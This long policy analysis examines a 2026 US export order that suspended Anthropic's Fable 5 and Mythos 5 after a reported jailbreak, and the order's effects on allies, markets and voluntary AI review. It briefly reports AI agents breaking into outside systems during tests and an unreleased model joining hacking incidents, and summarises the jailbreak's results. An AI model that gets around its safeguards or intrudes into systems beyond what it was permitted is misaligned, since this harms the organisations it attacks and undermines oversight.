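The government's case began with Anthropic's own warnings, repeated for months, that models of this class were too dangerous to release without strong safeguards. A major technology company had now reported a way around those safeguards. David Sacks, an adviser to the president and formerly the White House AI "czar", said the jailbreak enabled the "operability of a cyber weapon". He also said that Amodei had refused to fix the flaw or pull the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A senior White House official called export controls "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", in a Politico account quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*.

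Officials also had reason to hurry, because if attackers could use Fable 5 to break into computer systems, a regulation issued months later would not undo the damage. An administration official told Axios that the models had to stay locked down, perhaps for a few weeks, until the government had strengthened its own defences (*Scoop*, 2026). Some reports said that a group linked to China might have gained access, but The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable 5, clearing the model's return* cautions that this claim rests on anonymous sources.

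Anthropic replied that the jailbreak was narrow. In the Amazon report, Fable 5 had identified some software vulnerabilities and, in one case, produced code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic later found that less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could reproduce the exploit demonstration. If those tests are right, foreigners blocked from Fable 5 could still have used other models to do everything described in the report. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting Anthropic's position.

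These results do not fully address the government's concern, because they cover what the Amazon researchers got out of Fable 5, while officials were worried about what a more determined attacker might get by the same method. Nobody outside the government can judge the NSA's conclusion without seeing its evidence. However, Commerce's testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, examined the safeguards from before and after the repair, and Anthropic says the center's researchers agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". Kessler named the center when the House committee asked who had assessed the danger. If Anthropic's account is accurate, the government's own specialists thought well of the safeguards whose failure had supposedly made the order necessary. A flaw in otherwise strong safeguards is a reason to repair them more than a reason for a worldwide recall.

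The flaw in Fable 5 also does not explain why Lutnick restricted Mythos 5. Anthropic had deliberately given Mythos 5 fewer cyber safeguards and relied on controlling who could use it, so officials learned nothing new about it from a way around Fable 5's classifiers. The earlier argument over who could use Mythos is a better explanation. It also fits the partial exemption of 26 June, which restored access to Mythos 5 first, for American organisations that the government had approved.

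Anthropic's objection to the process was stronger than its objection to the power itself. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the company agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a statutory process "grounded in technical facts". Amodei had argued for this power in an essay two days before the letter. But Lutnick's letter contained no technical details, and Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of the jailbreak. A company cannot easily fix a flaw or show that it is harmless without a written account of it. Urgency might excuse the lack of written details on the first evening, but officials could have sent their findings the next day.

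Anthropic also warned that withdrawing a model over any narrow jailbreak would "essentially halt all new model deployments", because no developer knows how to prevent jailbreaks entirely. This is a fair objection to a rule that Commerce never stated. The government may have had a higher threshold in mind, but neither Anthropic nor its competitors could tell what that threshold was.

### Whether officials singled Anthropic out

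Many observers suspected that the order was another punishment for Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon. Sacks had accused the company the previous October of using fear to win regulation that suited it. Hegseth publicly celebrated the order, writing that "every passing day proves" he had been right to expel Anthropic from the Pentagon. According to Rozenshtein, the government reportedly had no plans for similar controls on other models with comparable hacking skills. Jassy had told Bessent that his concern covered the whole industry, but only Anthropic received a letter.

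There are also good reasons to doubt that punishment was the aim. The complaint came from Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic and had no obvious wish to harm it. The NSA had objected to the spread of Mythos on security grounds before Amazon's report. The published undertakings do not mention autonomous weapons or surveillance. If officials wanted to use the shutdown as leverage in the Pentagon dispute, they gave it up after 18 days without getting anything in return.

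On 26 June, OpenAI said it would initially release its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked it to limit the release this way. Their concern therefore extended beyond Anthropic, but OpenAI received a request and Anthropic an order. This may be because the companies responded differently, since officials say Anthropic had refused a request before it received the order. Agreeing was also easier for OpenAI, because delaying a launch is less disruptive than withdrawing a model that people already use.

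The known facts fit a real security scare better than a plan to punish Anthropic, though the earlier quarrel probably made officials less patient. A senior official quoted in Fox Business's *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* blamed the company's attitude for the order, and the talks improved once Amodei stepped back. Officials' motives are harder to establish here than in the Pentagon case, where Judge Lin could infer them from officials' own posts and memos. Lutnick's letter contains no comparable evidence, and no court has examined the records behind it.

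### The order and the policy of light regulation

President Trump's administration had presented itself as an opponent of AI licensing. In May 2025, the Commerce Department announced that it was withdrawing the AI Diffusion Rule, a Biden-era regulation that capped exports of advanced chips to many countries and put the weights of some AI models on the export control list. The department said the rule "would have stifled American innovation". On 2 June 2026, ten days before Lutnick sent his letter, the president signed an executive order on voluntary testing that expressly ruled out mandatory licensing.

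Commerce also had fewer legal tools because the Biden rule had been withdrawn. The rule would have given model weights their own entry on the control list, which any developer could have read in advance. It would not have applied to ordinary users of a model on a remote server, so Lutnick's order went further than the regulation his department had rejected as too burdensome.

The administration could argue that its actions were consistent, since a government can leave an industry alone in normal times and still act in an emergency, and the executive order did not repeal the export laws. But then it needed to tell developers what it would treat as an emergency. Mayer Brown noted that BIS could have published a temporary control with technical thresholds for every developer. Such a control would have been compatible with a light general policy, and companies could have checked their own models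 against the thresholds.

Officials acted as though they were approving models one at a time. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* argued that they had wanted to block Fable 5 for everyone and used export law to do it. Their demand before the letter supports this reading, because they had asked Anthropic to fix the model or remove it from the market, not to screen out foreigners. When Lutnick lifted the controls, he wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5".

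The order also conflicted with the administration's programme to promote exports of American AI. Dean Ball, a former Trump adviser on AI, told Axios that the readiness to cut off foreign users so abruptly showed that the programme's strategy was "no longer relevant" to decision makers (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

Kessler did little to resolve the conflict in July. He told the House committee that he did not think more regulation "equates to more national security". He also said companies now knew that BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit the spread of their models if they did not follow the voluntary process in the June executive order. A developer that took both remarks seriously would expect few written rules but still be wary of releasing a powerful model without asking first.

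## Effects of the export order on customers, allies and foreign competitors

Customers around the world lost Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on the evening of 12 June, including those who used them through large cloud platforms. The cloud companies could not keep the models running because Commerce's order bound Anthropic, as Woodward and Rogoyski explain in *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026). Some businesses had built the models into their production systems, and their work stopped mid-task. Their contracts usually gave them no remedy. Companies had planned for supplier failures that the supplier could fix, but Anthropic could not lift the government's order.

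There is little evidence on how many customers the export order hurt. Chandler (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 Withdrawal Underscores Importance and Difficulty of 'sovereign AI' Strategies*, says only that British and European companies were "likely" to have suffered delays. His main source, Mark Boost, runs a British cloud provider that would gain if customers left American suppliers. According to *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog study of the shutdown, the research firm Forrester judged the direct losses limited because Fable 5 had been out for only three days. Customers could also go back to Claude Opus 4.8, which stayed online.

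Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window* reports that the payments company Stripe had used Fable 5 to overhaul a 50-million-line codebase in a day, a job its engineers had expected to take more than two months. Without Fable 5, a company with a similar project in June had to wait or do it more slowly.

Alex Stamos, chief security officer at the software security company Corridor, said US companies were rushing to sign backup contracts with foreign providers of open-weight models, Tom's Hardware reported in *US pulls the 'kill-switch' on Anthropic's Fable 5 AI models*. Spending data show a smaller change in the same direction. Among Ramp's business customers that buy AI, the share paying for platforms that serve open-source and Chinese models rose from 4.5 percent in January to 6.1 percent by July, according to Fortune (2026). Most of that period came before the order, and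 the two figures do not show whether the rise sped up afterwards.

### What allied governments said and did

Britain and the EU sought exemptions. Chandler reported that by 22 June the Trump administration was expected to refuse the British request and had discussed a "trusted partner" scheme with EU officials without committing to one. Four days later, Lutnick exempted only American companies and agencies. Allied users got Fable 5 back only when he lifted the order for everyone.

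Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that nobody had done anything wrong, but that Canada would be at fault if it did not "build out and diversify". President Macron of France warned that European governments could not build on models that might be switched off overnight, and promoted joint work with India on AI. A European Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, said the episode further illustrated the EU's need for technological sovereignty, but added that measures should not discriminate against partners. Much of the angriest language came from politicians who did not speak for a government. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, spoke of "digital colonization", and the French left-wing leader Jean-Luc Mélenchon called Europe a digital colony of the United States.

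Most of the funding that people cited in those weeks predates the order, so it cannot be counted as an effect of it. Britain had launched a £500 million fund for domestic AI companies in April and announced a £1.1 billion plan for AI hardware earlier in June. The European Commission had also published its technological sovereignty package before Anthropic shut the models down. These programmes are evidence that governments were already worried about dependence.

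France made the clearest change in procurement. According to Tom's Hardware, it cited the loss of the Anthropic models when it announced that it would replace Palantir with a French supplier. The order did not involve Palantir, so the damage to trust spread to another American company. But France was also moving its ministries off WhatsApp and may have wanted to replace Palantir anyway.

Other responses were still proposals. Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, suggested that the EU explore bringing Anthropic to Europe, though he did not say whether he meant a subsidiary or a looser arrangement. Twenty British MPs backed an amendment that would require their government to publish a digital sovereignty strategy within a year. The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) called for a European preference in public procurement and more computing power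 for European frontier research. It also described an opportunity to recruit foreign developers who worked for American companies.

Buying habits were slower to change. Boost complained that about 90 percent of the British government's cloud spending still went to the largest American providers, including recent deals for the tax authority and the Ministry of Defence. The French defence company Thales was working with Google Cloud on a "sovereign cloud" for Germany.

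### Whether the order targeted Europe

The French AI and Digital Council called the shutdown a "kill switch" and wrote that the United States had deliberately targeted non-US users as part of its strategy to contain China. Théodore Christakis, a law professor at the University of Grenoble Alpes, argues instead in *The Anthropic episode* that the order was a security measure, perhaps a mistaken or disproportionate one, and that officials singled out foreigners only because of the law they had to use.

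He notes that officials' first demand would have taken the model from Americans too. To enforce it, they needed a power that worked immediately. Emergency economic sanctions would have required the president to declare a national emergency over a threat originating largely abroad. The Defense Production Act is better suited to making a company produce something than to making it stop. No US agency can recall AI software the way the Food and Drug Administration can act against unsafe drugs. Export controls were available at once, but they regulate what foreign persons receive, so the order had to apply to them. Americans lost the models as well, which suggests that the order was not meant to punish Europe.

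This explanation is convincing for the order of 12 June, but it fits the exemption of 26 June less well, because for four days approved American organisations could use Mythos 5 while allied defenders of hospitals and power grids could not. By then officials had had two weeks to consult allies, but they did not include them in the exemption. That looks more like indifference to allies than hostility.

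Christakis calls nationality a poor test of danger, since the order shut out French and British security teams but not American criminals. He points out that the EU has long argued for restricting AI systems with unsafe capabilities, and that European officials would have faced pressure to act on a similar warning. But he accepts that the dependence is real. A European hospital that loses a security tool is equally exposed whether Washington meant to harm it or overlooked it.

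### Why most states cannot build their own frontier models

Woodward and Rogoyski, both of the University of Surrey, base their argument on that dependence. They say that frontier models increasingly matter for cyber defence, and that the producing state has proved able to revoke access to them within days. As an example of the threat, they cite an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. A group that Anthropic linked to the Chinese state used Claude for an estimated 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work against about thirty organisations. A country that loses access to the best models may still face attackers who use them through ordinary commercial accounts, or who use open-weight models nearly as good.

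Woodward and Rogoyski think sovereign AI, the obvious remedy, is out of reach for almost every state when it comes to frontier models. Sovereign AI is AI that a state can use without another state being able to cut it off. They cite estimates that the cost of a frontier training run has grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016 and will pass a billion dollars by 2027. A cluster of 100,000 AI chips costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Britain's Isambard-AI supercomputer draws about 5 megawatts. The United States and China together control roughly 90 percent of the computing power used for frontier AI.

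Heavy spending has not freed rich countries from depending on the United States for AI. The United Arab Emirates has reportedly invested $148 billion in AI at home and abroad since early 2024, but it still relies on American chips and has accepted limits on cooperation with China to get them. About 70 percent of the sovereign AI projects indexed by the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, have a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners are American.

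The computing power needed to reach a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which softens the export order's effects somewhat because a determined state can build something like last year's model. That is enough for much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which flaws to patch first, although attackers may have newer models.

Woodward and Rogoyski therefore propose several layers of protection, starting with diplomacy. Allies should negotiate guarantees of access, with published criteria for any restriction, consultation beforehand and exemptions for allied defenders. A government should also pay for domestic data centres that can run models for sensitive work, at an estimated cost of tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Important organisations should have at least two suppliers, preferably one American and one Chinese, plus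 an open-weight model as a fallback, and regularly practise switching to it. Small states can share computing power. All of them need people who can test and operate the models, and Woodward and Rogoyski warn against neglecting passwords and software updates, because most successful attacks still exploit basic failings.

The paper's own account of satellite navigation weakens its case for diplomatic guarantees of access to AI models. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian GPS signal for years, and after it stopped in 2000 it kept the ability to deny the service in a crisis. Europe built Galileo despite its alliance with Washington because, in the paper's words, such assurances "are never fully credible". A guarantee of access to AI models would have the same weakness. It could still be useful, since advance notice would give a hospital or bank time to switch, but a government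 would be unwise to rely on it without a domestic fallback.

The June shutdown was also a mild test of the dependence they describe, because Anthropic's older models stayed online and the newest ones came back within weeks. They concede that they are generalising from a single case. An order covering every American model would do far more damage, and the planning they recommend makes most sense as preparation for such an order.

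### Mistral's gains

European customers who wanted a supplier outside American control had one prominent choice, the French developer Mistral, which publishes open-weight models and lets customers run some products on their own machines. On 8 September it raised €3 billion at a valuation of more than €20 billion and said it had over 125 enterprise clients, according to Deutscher (2026), in *Open-source AI developer Mistral closes €3B funding round*. Microsoft had agreed in July to put billions of dollars into Mistral's European computing capacity. Hsiao (2026), in *Microsoft's multibillion-dollar Mistral deal gives regulated industries European alternative to US-controlled AI*, linked that deal to growing concern among European company boards and ministries about relying on American-operated infrastructure.

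The timing suggests that the order helped Mistral attract money, but Mistral was already growing fast. In April it forecast monthly revenue of $80 million by the end of the year. At a Paris summit before the order, it also announced a target of €1 billion in revenue for 2026, VentureBeat reported. Without comparable revenue figures from before and after June, nobody can say how many customers came to Mistral because of Fable 5.

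Mistral is also less independent of the United States than its appeal suggests. Samsung of South Korea led its September funding round, but the American companies Nvidia and Salesforce, the latter through its investment arm, also took part. A customer that runs Mistral's open models on its own hardware has good protection from an order like Lutnick's, but less if it rents them from Microsoft.

### Chinese models before and after June

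Critics of the order expected China to benefit most. The Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* predicted that countries might avoid American AI and "turn elsewhere, likely to Chinese AI offerings". CEPA, another Washington think tank, wrote that European and Asian customers were already looking for "less erratic sources". A July analysis from the Peterson Institute for International Economics, cited by Woodward and Rogoyski, warned in its title that ad hoc controls on US models "could help China".

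One way to test this is with usage data from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes software developers' requests to competing AI models. OpenRouter counts tokens, the short pieces of text that models read and write. Its data leave out anyone who buys directly from an AI developer or a cloud company, so they overrepresent customers who switch easily and care about price.

Chinese models were gaining share quickly on OpenRouter well before June. They handled 4.5 percent of US companies' tokens in the first half of 2025 and at least 30 percent in every week from 8 February 2026, according to CNBC figures in *Chinese AI Models Now Capture Up to 46% of US Enterprise Token* (Park, 2026). Among all OpenRouter customers, Chinese models took the weekly lead around the end of April and still held it in late November, according to Yicai Global's *Chinese LLMs Rank First in Call Volume on OpenRouter*.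 Price is the most likely reason. Gordon (2026) reported that a million output tokens cost $3.48 from DeepSeek's V4 Pro and $50 from Fable 5.

The gains continued after the order. Bloomberg put Chinese models' share of the tokens US companies used at roughly 60 percent in July, and the financial site GuruFocus put it at 63 percent for the first week of that month, according to eWeek's *Chinese AI Models Capture 60% of U.S. Business Token Usage on OpenRouter* (2026). CNBC's figures, published on 7 July, peaked at 46 percent. GuruFocus's figure is 17 points higher although the two counts cover nearly the same weeks, so at least part of the difference probably comes from different ways of counting.

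The weekly shares in *Quantitative Analysis* are more useful because they use one method throughout June. The table gives each developer's percentage of OpenRouter tokens, and the last column totals the shares of the five Chinese developers in the study.

| Week | Anthropic | Z.ai (GLM models) | DeepSeek | Xiaomi | MiniMax | Tencent | Five Chinese developers together |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
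| 2–8 June | 19.1 | 0 | 28.9 | 12.3 | 12.0 | 13.6 | 66.8 |
| 9–15 June | 20.7 | 0 | 24.5 | 14.3 | 15.6 | 13.2 | 67.6 |
| 16–22 June | 17.7 | 4.7 | 25.3 | 14.3 | 11.6 | 11.3 | 67.2 |
| 23–29 June | 17.6 | 6.7 | 22.1 | 15.1 | 11.3 | 10.6 | 65.8 |

The blog concludes that Z.ai, a Beijing company, took the 3.1 points of share that Anthropic lost after launch week. Z.ai announced GLM-5.2, a cheap open-weight coding model, four days after the order, while its strongest American competitor was offline. But MiniMax lost 4.3 points over the same two weeks, and no government had acted against its models. GLM-5.2 seems to have taken customers from competitors generally, including Chinese ones, and the combined share of the five Chinese developers listed fell slightly over the month. Developers that the blog does not list gained nearly five points, and some of them may also be Chinese.

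Anthropic's loss of share on OpenRouter looks smaller if measured from the week before Fable 5 came out, when its share was 19.1 percent. Because OpenRouter was growing, Anthropic handled roughly a fifth more tokens there in the last week of June than in the first. It would presumably have handled more with Fable 5 available, but the figures cannot show how much.

Token counts also overstate open-weight models' share of spending. The share of tokens going to these models, many of them Chinese, rose from 31 percent in December 2025 to 78 percent in late November 2026, according to OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026). Closed models still took almost three-quarters of the spending. CEPA's claim that China now has the larger share of the AI market may be right for token volume on OpenRouter, but it is wrong for revenue there.

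The order probably gave Chinese developers some extra customers and a lot of publicity. It also gave companies a reason besides price to try open-weight models, which no government can switch off remotely once a customer has downloaded them. That could have a larger effect over several years than the June figures show. But most of the Chinese rise on OpenRouter came before the order, so the order could not have caused most of it.

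### The dispute over Kimi K3

On 16 July, two weeks after Fable 5 returned, the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, and promised to publish its weights by 27 July. The order may have made customers more interested in Kimi K3, but it did not lead Moonshot to build it, since the company could hardly have planned, trained and tested a model of that size in the five weeks after 12 June. Some critics nevertheless treated strong Chinese releases that summer as a consequence of the order.

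The British and American governments' AI testing bodies published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability on 23 July. They tested it on 41 recent flaws in the software that runs web code in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never achieved the most serious result, running arbitrary code, while the best closed models did so on about twenty of the flaws. The testers also used a simulated company network that would take a human expert about twenty hours to attack. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the strongest closed models. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would get less help from those models. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks.

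These results weaken the security case for the June order only a little. The gap on the hardest tasks was still wide in July, and a government that wanted a few weeks to repair its own systems could reasonably value that gap. But foreign attackers could soon download a model capable of an occasional complete intrusion, and export licensing would not stop them. Graylin and Rosenwasser argue more generally that export controls cannot prevent frontier AI from spreading.

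On 22 July, after reports that Washington was considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models, the Little Tech Association, writing for 179 founders and companies, asked officials to regulate how people use and host such models instead of whether anyone may publish them. Two days later, Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta, Mistral and others argued in a joint statement that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use. OpenAI and Anthropic did not sign it, and they were making the opposite case to policymakers that week, according to an Axios report that Woodward and Rogoyski cite. All of these companies had money at stake. Nvidia sells the chips that run open models, and OpenAI and Anthropic lose business to those models. Anthropic was also asking for limits on the models its customers had turned to when the government cut off their access to Fable 5.

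No general block had taken effect by late November, when two DeepSeek models were still the most used on OpenRouter, an American platform. The threat of a block still makes open-weight models a less reliable fallback, because a country that adopts them to escape American control may find that American cloud companies can no longer host them. Beijing could also stop its developers from publishing their best work. Woodward and Rogoyski advise governments to keep their own copies of the weights and enough hardware to run them. For Kimi K3, Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips working together, which a national government can afford but a small company usually cannot. A stored copy would remain usable if Washington or Beijing restricted access, though it would fall further behind the frontier with every new release.

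## Voluntary pre-release review and the September 2026 White House accord

Ten days before the Commerce Department took Fable 5 offline, President Trump signed an executive order that created a voluntary process for the government to examine such models before release. Several developers have since given officials early access to new models, and six companies signed a broader safety accord in September. No law required the companies to do any of this, but they had just seen the government shut down a competitor's best product in one evening.

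### The order of 2 June

Trump revoked President Biden's AI order at the start of his second term, and his administration returned to safety reviews slowly. On 5 May 2026 it announced that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had reached voluntary testing agreements with several leading developers, according to EY. Trump was due to sign a wider order on 21 May with technology executives present, but he cancelled the event because he disliked the text. PBS's *Trump signs executive order* quotes him as saying he did not want to "get in the way of that lead" over China. He signed a later version on 2 June without a livestream or public ceremony, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

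The final text, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's civilian cybersecurity agency 60 days to design the review. They also had to develop a classified test of how well AI models can hack. The NSA's director uses the test to decide which models are "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days, and may work with officials to choose "trusted partners" to receive it early.

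Under the order, the 30-day period comes before release to the trusted partners, although press reports usually describe it as a wait before public release. A developer that followed every step would therefore wait for the government, then release to the partners, and then sell to everyone else. The order does not limit how long the partner stage can last.

The order also states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". This protects developers less than it seems to, because it only prevents officials from using that section to build a licensing system, and another clause preserves agencies' powers under other laws. Ten days later, Commerce Secretary Lutnick used export law and did not have to rely on the order. A developer could not have sued over a breach of the order either, because it creates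 no enforceable rights. The law firm Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) called the order voluntary in form but noted how much permanent machinery it sets up.

### OpenAI's limited launch

OpenAI had its next model, GPT-5.6, ready while Fable 5 was still offline. The White House offices for cybersecurity and science policy asked OpenAI to release the model only to a small group at first. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) reported that this was the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its launch.

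OpenAI agreed, and on 26 June it began a staged release, giving the model to selected users before general availability. Its announcement, *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026), said that it had told the government who these partners were. Other accounts describe tighter government control. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026), Altman told staff that the administration would approve customers case by case, and *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo* puts the number of approved organisations at about 20. OpenAI kept the choice of customers if it only passed on a list of names, but if officials approved each name, they were running a licensing system for those two weeks, whatever the order said.

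OpenAI said publicly that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users, companies and cyber defenders. It went along anyway because it thought this was "the strongest path to broader availability". OpenAI seems to have expected that refusing would delay that availability longer, and Anthropic's experience gave it good reason to.

The White House cleared the model after technical tests and talks with OpenAI's executives, according to an Axios report cited in *ChatGPT creator to launch 'strongest model yet' after delay* (Holmberg, 2026). OpenAI released the model to the public on 9 July, 13 days after the preview began.

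*'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Google followed on 21 July, when it said that the government had received its 3.5 Flash Cyber model before release. Anthropic had promised government evaluators early access when Commerce lifted the export order. By late July, the three leading American developers had all accepted some form of early review, but on different terms. OpenAI restricted its customers, Google only described sharing a model, and Anthropic made its promise to a department that could reimpose the licence requirement. Consulting officials before a major launch had become normal that summer, but it is much less clear that a fixed procedure existed.

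### The unpublished framework

The framework that the June order called for should have supplied that procedure. A White House official said it was complete by the 1 August deadline, but would not reveal its contents or when companies would start using it, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft. On 4 August, officials went through the framework with a larger group that included Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia, but had no plans to publish it.

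*Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* (Nolan, 2026) gives the fullest account of the framework's contents. The framework reportedly covers closed models that are state of the art and pose national security risks, though a person familiar with the briefing said officials had not clearly defined either condition. Officials want developers to submit models that are nearly ready for launch. During the review, the model would stay in a high-security environment that logs all access, and the developer's employees would have limited use of it.

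That last rule could slow research, because developers use unreleased models in their own work and might have to do without their best one for a month. It could also improve safety, because an unreleased model can cause harm from inside the company, as OpenAI learned when one took part in that summer's hacking incidents.

The order classified the NSA's hacking test and the threshold but not the framework. Some secrecy is reasonable, because if the NSA published the test, developers could train a model to score just below the threshold, and adversaries might learn what the agency looks for. Those risks do not justify hiding how long a review lasts, who sees the model or how officials choose trusted partners. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations called the decision "baffling" and objected to "secret, voluntary rules", Forlini reports. Semafor's *White House silent on public release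 of its AI framework* points out that companies left out of the briefing would have to decide whether to opt in to terms they had not seen.

The secrecy also makes it hard to say whether the review has become routine since July. When a developer launches a model, as Anthropic later did with Fable 5.1, outsiders cannot tell whether the NSA examined it first unless the company or the government says so.

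### What the six companies promised

On 29 September, Trump and six technology leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new name for AI. The six were Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Elon Musk of xAI. The accord is under 400 words long. It is broader than the June order because it covers biological and chemical dangers as well as hacking, but the companies do not promise in it to show models to the government before release.

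*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes four layers of control. The accord had no timetable until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force and agreed on the dates below.

| Layer | Promise in the accord | Date agreed on 3 December |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from hacking other systems | Roadmap by 31 December 2026, minimum standards by 31 January 2027 |
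| Internal team | Check that the controls work and that the company fixes problems | Form the team by 31 December 2026 |
| Outside auditor | Assess independently whether the controls work | Hire the auditor by 31 December 2026 |
| Board committee | Receive the teams' and auditors' reports and ensure that the company fixes problems | Aim to meet by 31 January 2027 |

The dates make it possible to catch a company that does nothing, but they are a much weaker test of safety. As Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, so a company can meet its own deadline by signing a contract with one. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, commits the companies only to "aim" for the board meeting. The auditors report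 to the company's own directors, who may not want to publish bad news.

The accord has no penalties. Trump called it "morally binding", and Musk said the executives had more or less agreed to "grading each other's homework". Eric Barbry, a French lawyer quoted in New Vision's *What's in Trump's AI deal and who has reacted?* (2026), asked who would punish a company that broke its word. But he added that companies cannot simply ignore such codes while calls for regulation are growing.

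The accord may have limited legal force through the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which can sue companies that deceive consumers. A signatory that advertised safety controls it did not have could be taking a legal risk. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, is a vice chair of the task force. But the FTC would have to choose to bring a case, and it would have few claims to challenge if the company had said little in public.

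Another vice chair is Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who negotiated with Anthropic and then wrote the memo behind its blacklisting. Anthropic must now talk to him about its compliance with the accord while his department still excludes the company. Although the accord is voluntary, Anthropic is unlikely to treat his requests as optional.

### Whether fear of another export order made them sign

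The export order gave every frontier developer a reason to stay on good terms with Washington, and Kessler's warning to Congress in July reinforced that reason. Anthropic had the most to fear because Commerce could restore the company's licence requirement without notice, and the company was preparing to sell shares to the public.

Yet the accord does not look like a concession that officials extracted. Zuckerberg proposed it and circulated the draft, according to Semafor and Politico reports summarised in *‘This is a start’: Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord* (Stan, 2026). The idea came from his conversation with House Speaker Mike Johnson at a state dinner the week before. Huang then helped gather support, and two of Politico's sources said that administration officials also helped shape the text. Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's Jeff Bezos attended the lunch where the others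 agreed to it, but neither company signed. Both companies do a lot of business with the government, so they evidently did not expect refusing to hurt them much. Their refusal is only moderate evidence about the other six, because an order against one model would hurt Anthropic or OpenAI more than a giant cloud company.

Other pressures fit the timing and content of the accord better. Several signatories had recently disclosed that their AI agents had broken into outside systems during tests, a problem the accord addresses. In a mid-September Reuters/Ipsos poll, 73 percent of respondents worried that AI companies had not done enough to prevent serious harm, and 55 percent thought slowing AI development would be good, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026). Congressional elections were five weeks away, and more than 20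 countries had just called for mandatory testing of the most advanced models. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) explains the accord as Washington's response to the safety failures and does not mention the export order.

The accord also required little new from the companies. Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026), in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*, note that the companies were already doing some of what it required or had promised to. In return, they got the president's assurance that same day that he would "never stifle" the technology. Fear of an order like the one in June probably explains much of OpenAI's behaviour that month. That fear was at most a background worry in the accord, and the companies seem to have cared more about calming the public and putting off legislation.

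### The 2023 commitments and how companies kept them

The White House had already tried voluntary commitments in July 2023, when the Biden administration announced eight of them by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised, among other things, to have people inside and outside the company test models before release, to protect unreleased model weights from theft, and to report publicly on what their models could and could not do. Nvidia and seven others joined that September. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces New AI Actions* (2024) reported that Apple had also signed, bringing the total to 16.

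*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) uses a detailed scoring system to rate 16 companies on the eight promises, based on what each company had disclosed. OpenAI scored highest at 83 percent, but the average was a little over 50 percent. On protecting model weights, the average was 17 percent, and 11 companies scored zero.

A score of zero does not prove that a company guards its models badly, since the researchers could count only public information and a careful company may keep its security measures secret. High scores also do not prove that the commitments changed anything, because a company might have tested its models anyway. But three years ago the companies made promises that outsiders could not check, and outsiders cannot check most of the accord either.

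The accord is better designed than the 2023 commitments in one respect, because those included outside testing but no standing auditor or board committee, so nobody was specifically responsible for noticing a broken promise. However, the Biden administration followed the commitments within months with an order that required some developers to report safety tests. Trump's revocation of that order showed how little a company can rely on a policy that depends on one president's signature, and the accord has no firmer basis.

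### Early access, audits and the advantage of size

Smaller developers and those that publish open-weight models told Nolan that the review framework could strengthen the companies that helped shape it. Customers might come to prefer closed models they regard as government-approved. The framework reportedly leaves out open-weight models, and companies that make them did not know whether they could submit one. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours light regulation, called the arrangement a "de facto licensing regime".

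The same exclusion could help those companies by sparing them the 30-day wait. The leaders may lose a month of sales on each major model, which is a long time in this industry. So far, the delays have affected the largest companies. OpenAI waited 13 days to sell GPT-5.6 widely, and a competitor with a comparable product could have used that time to win its customers.

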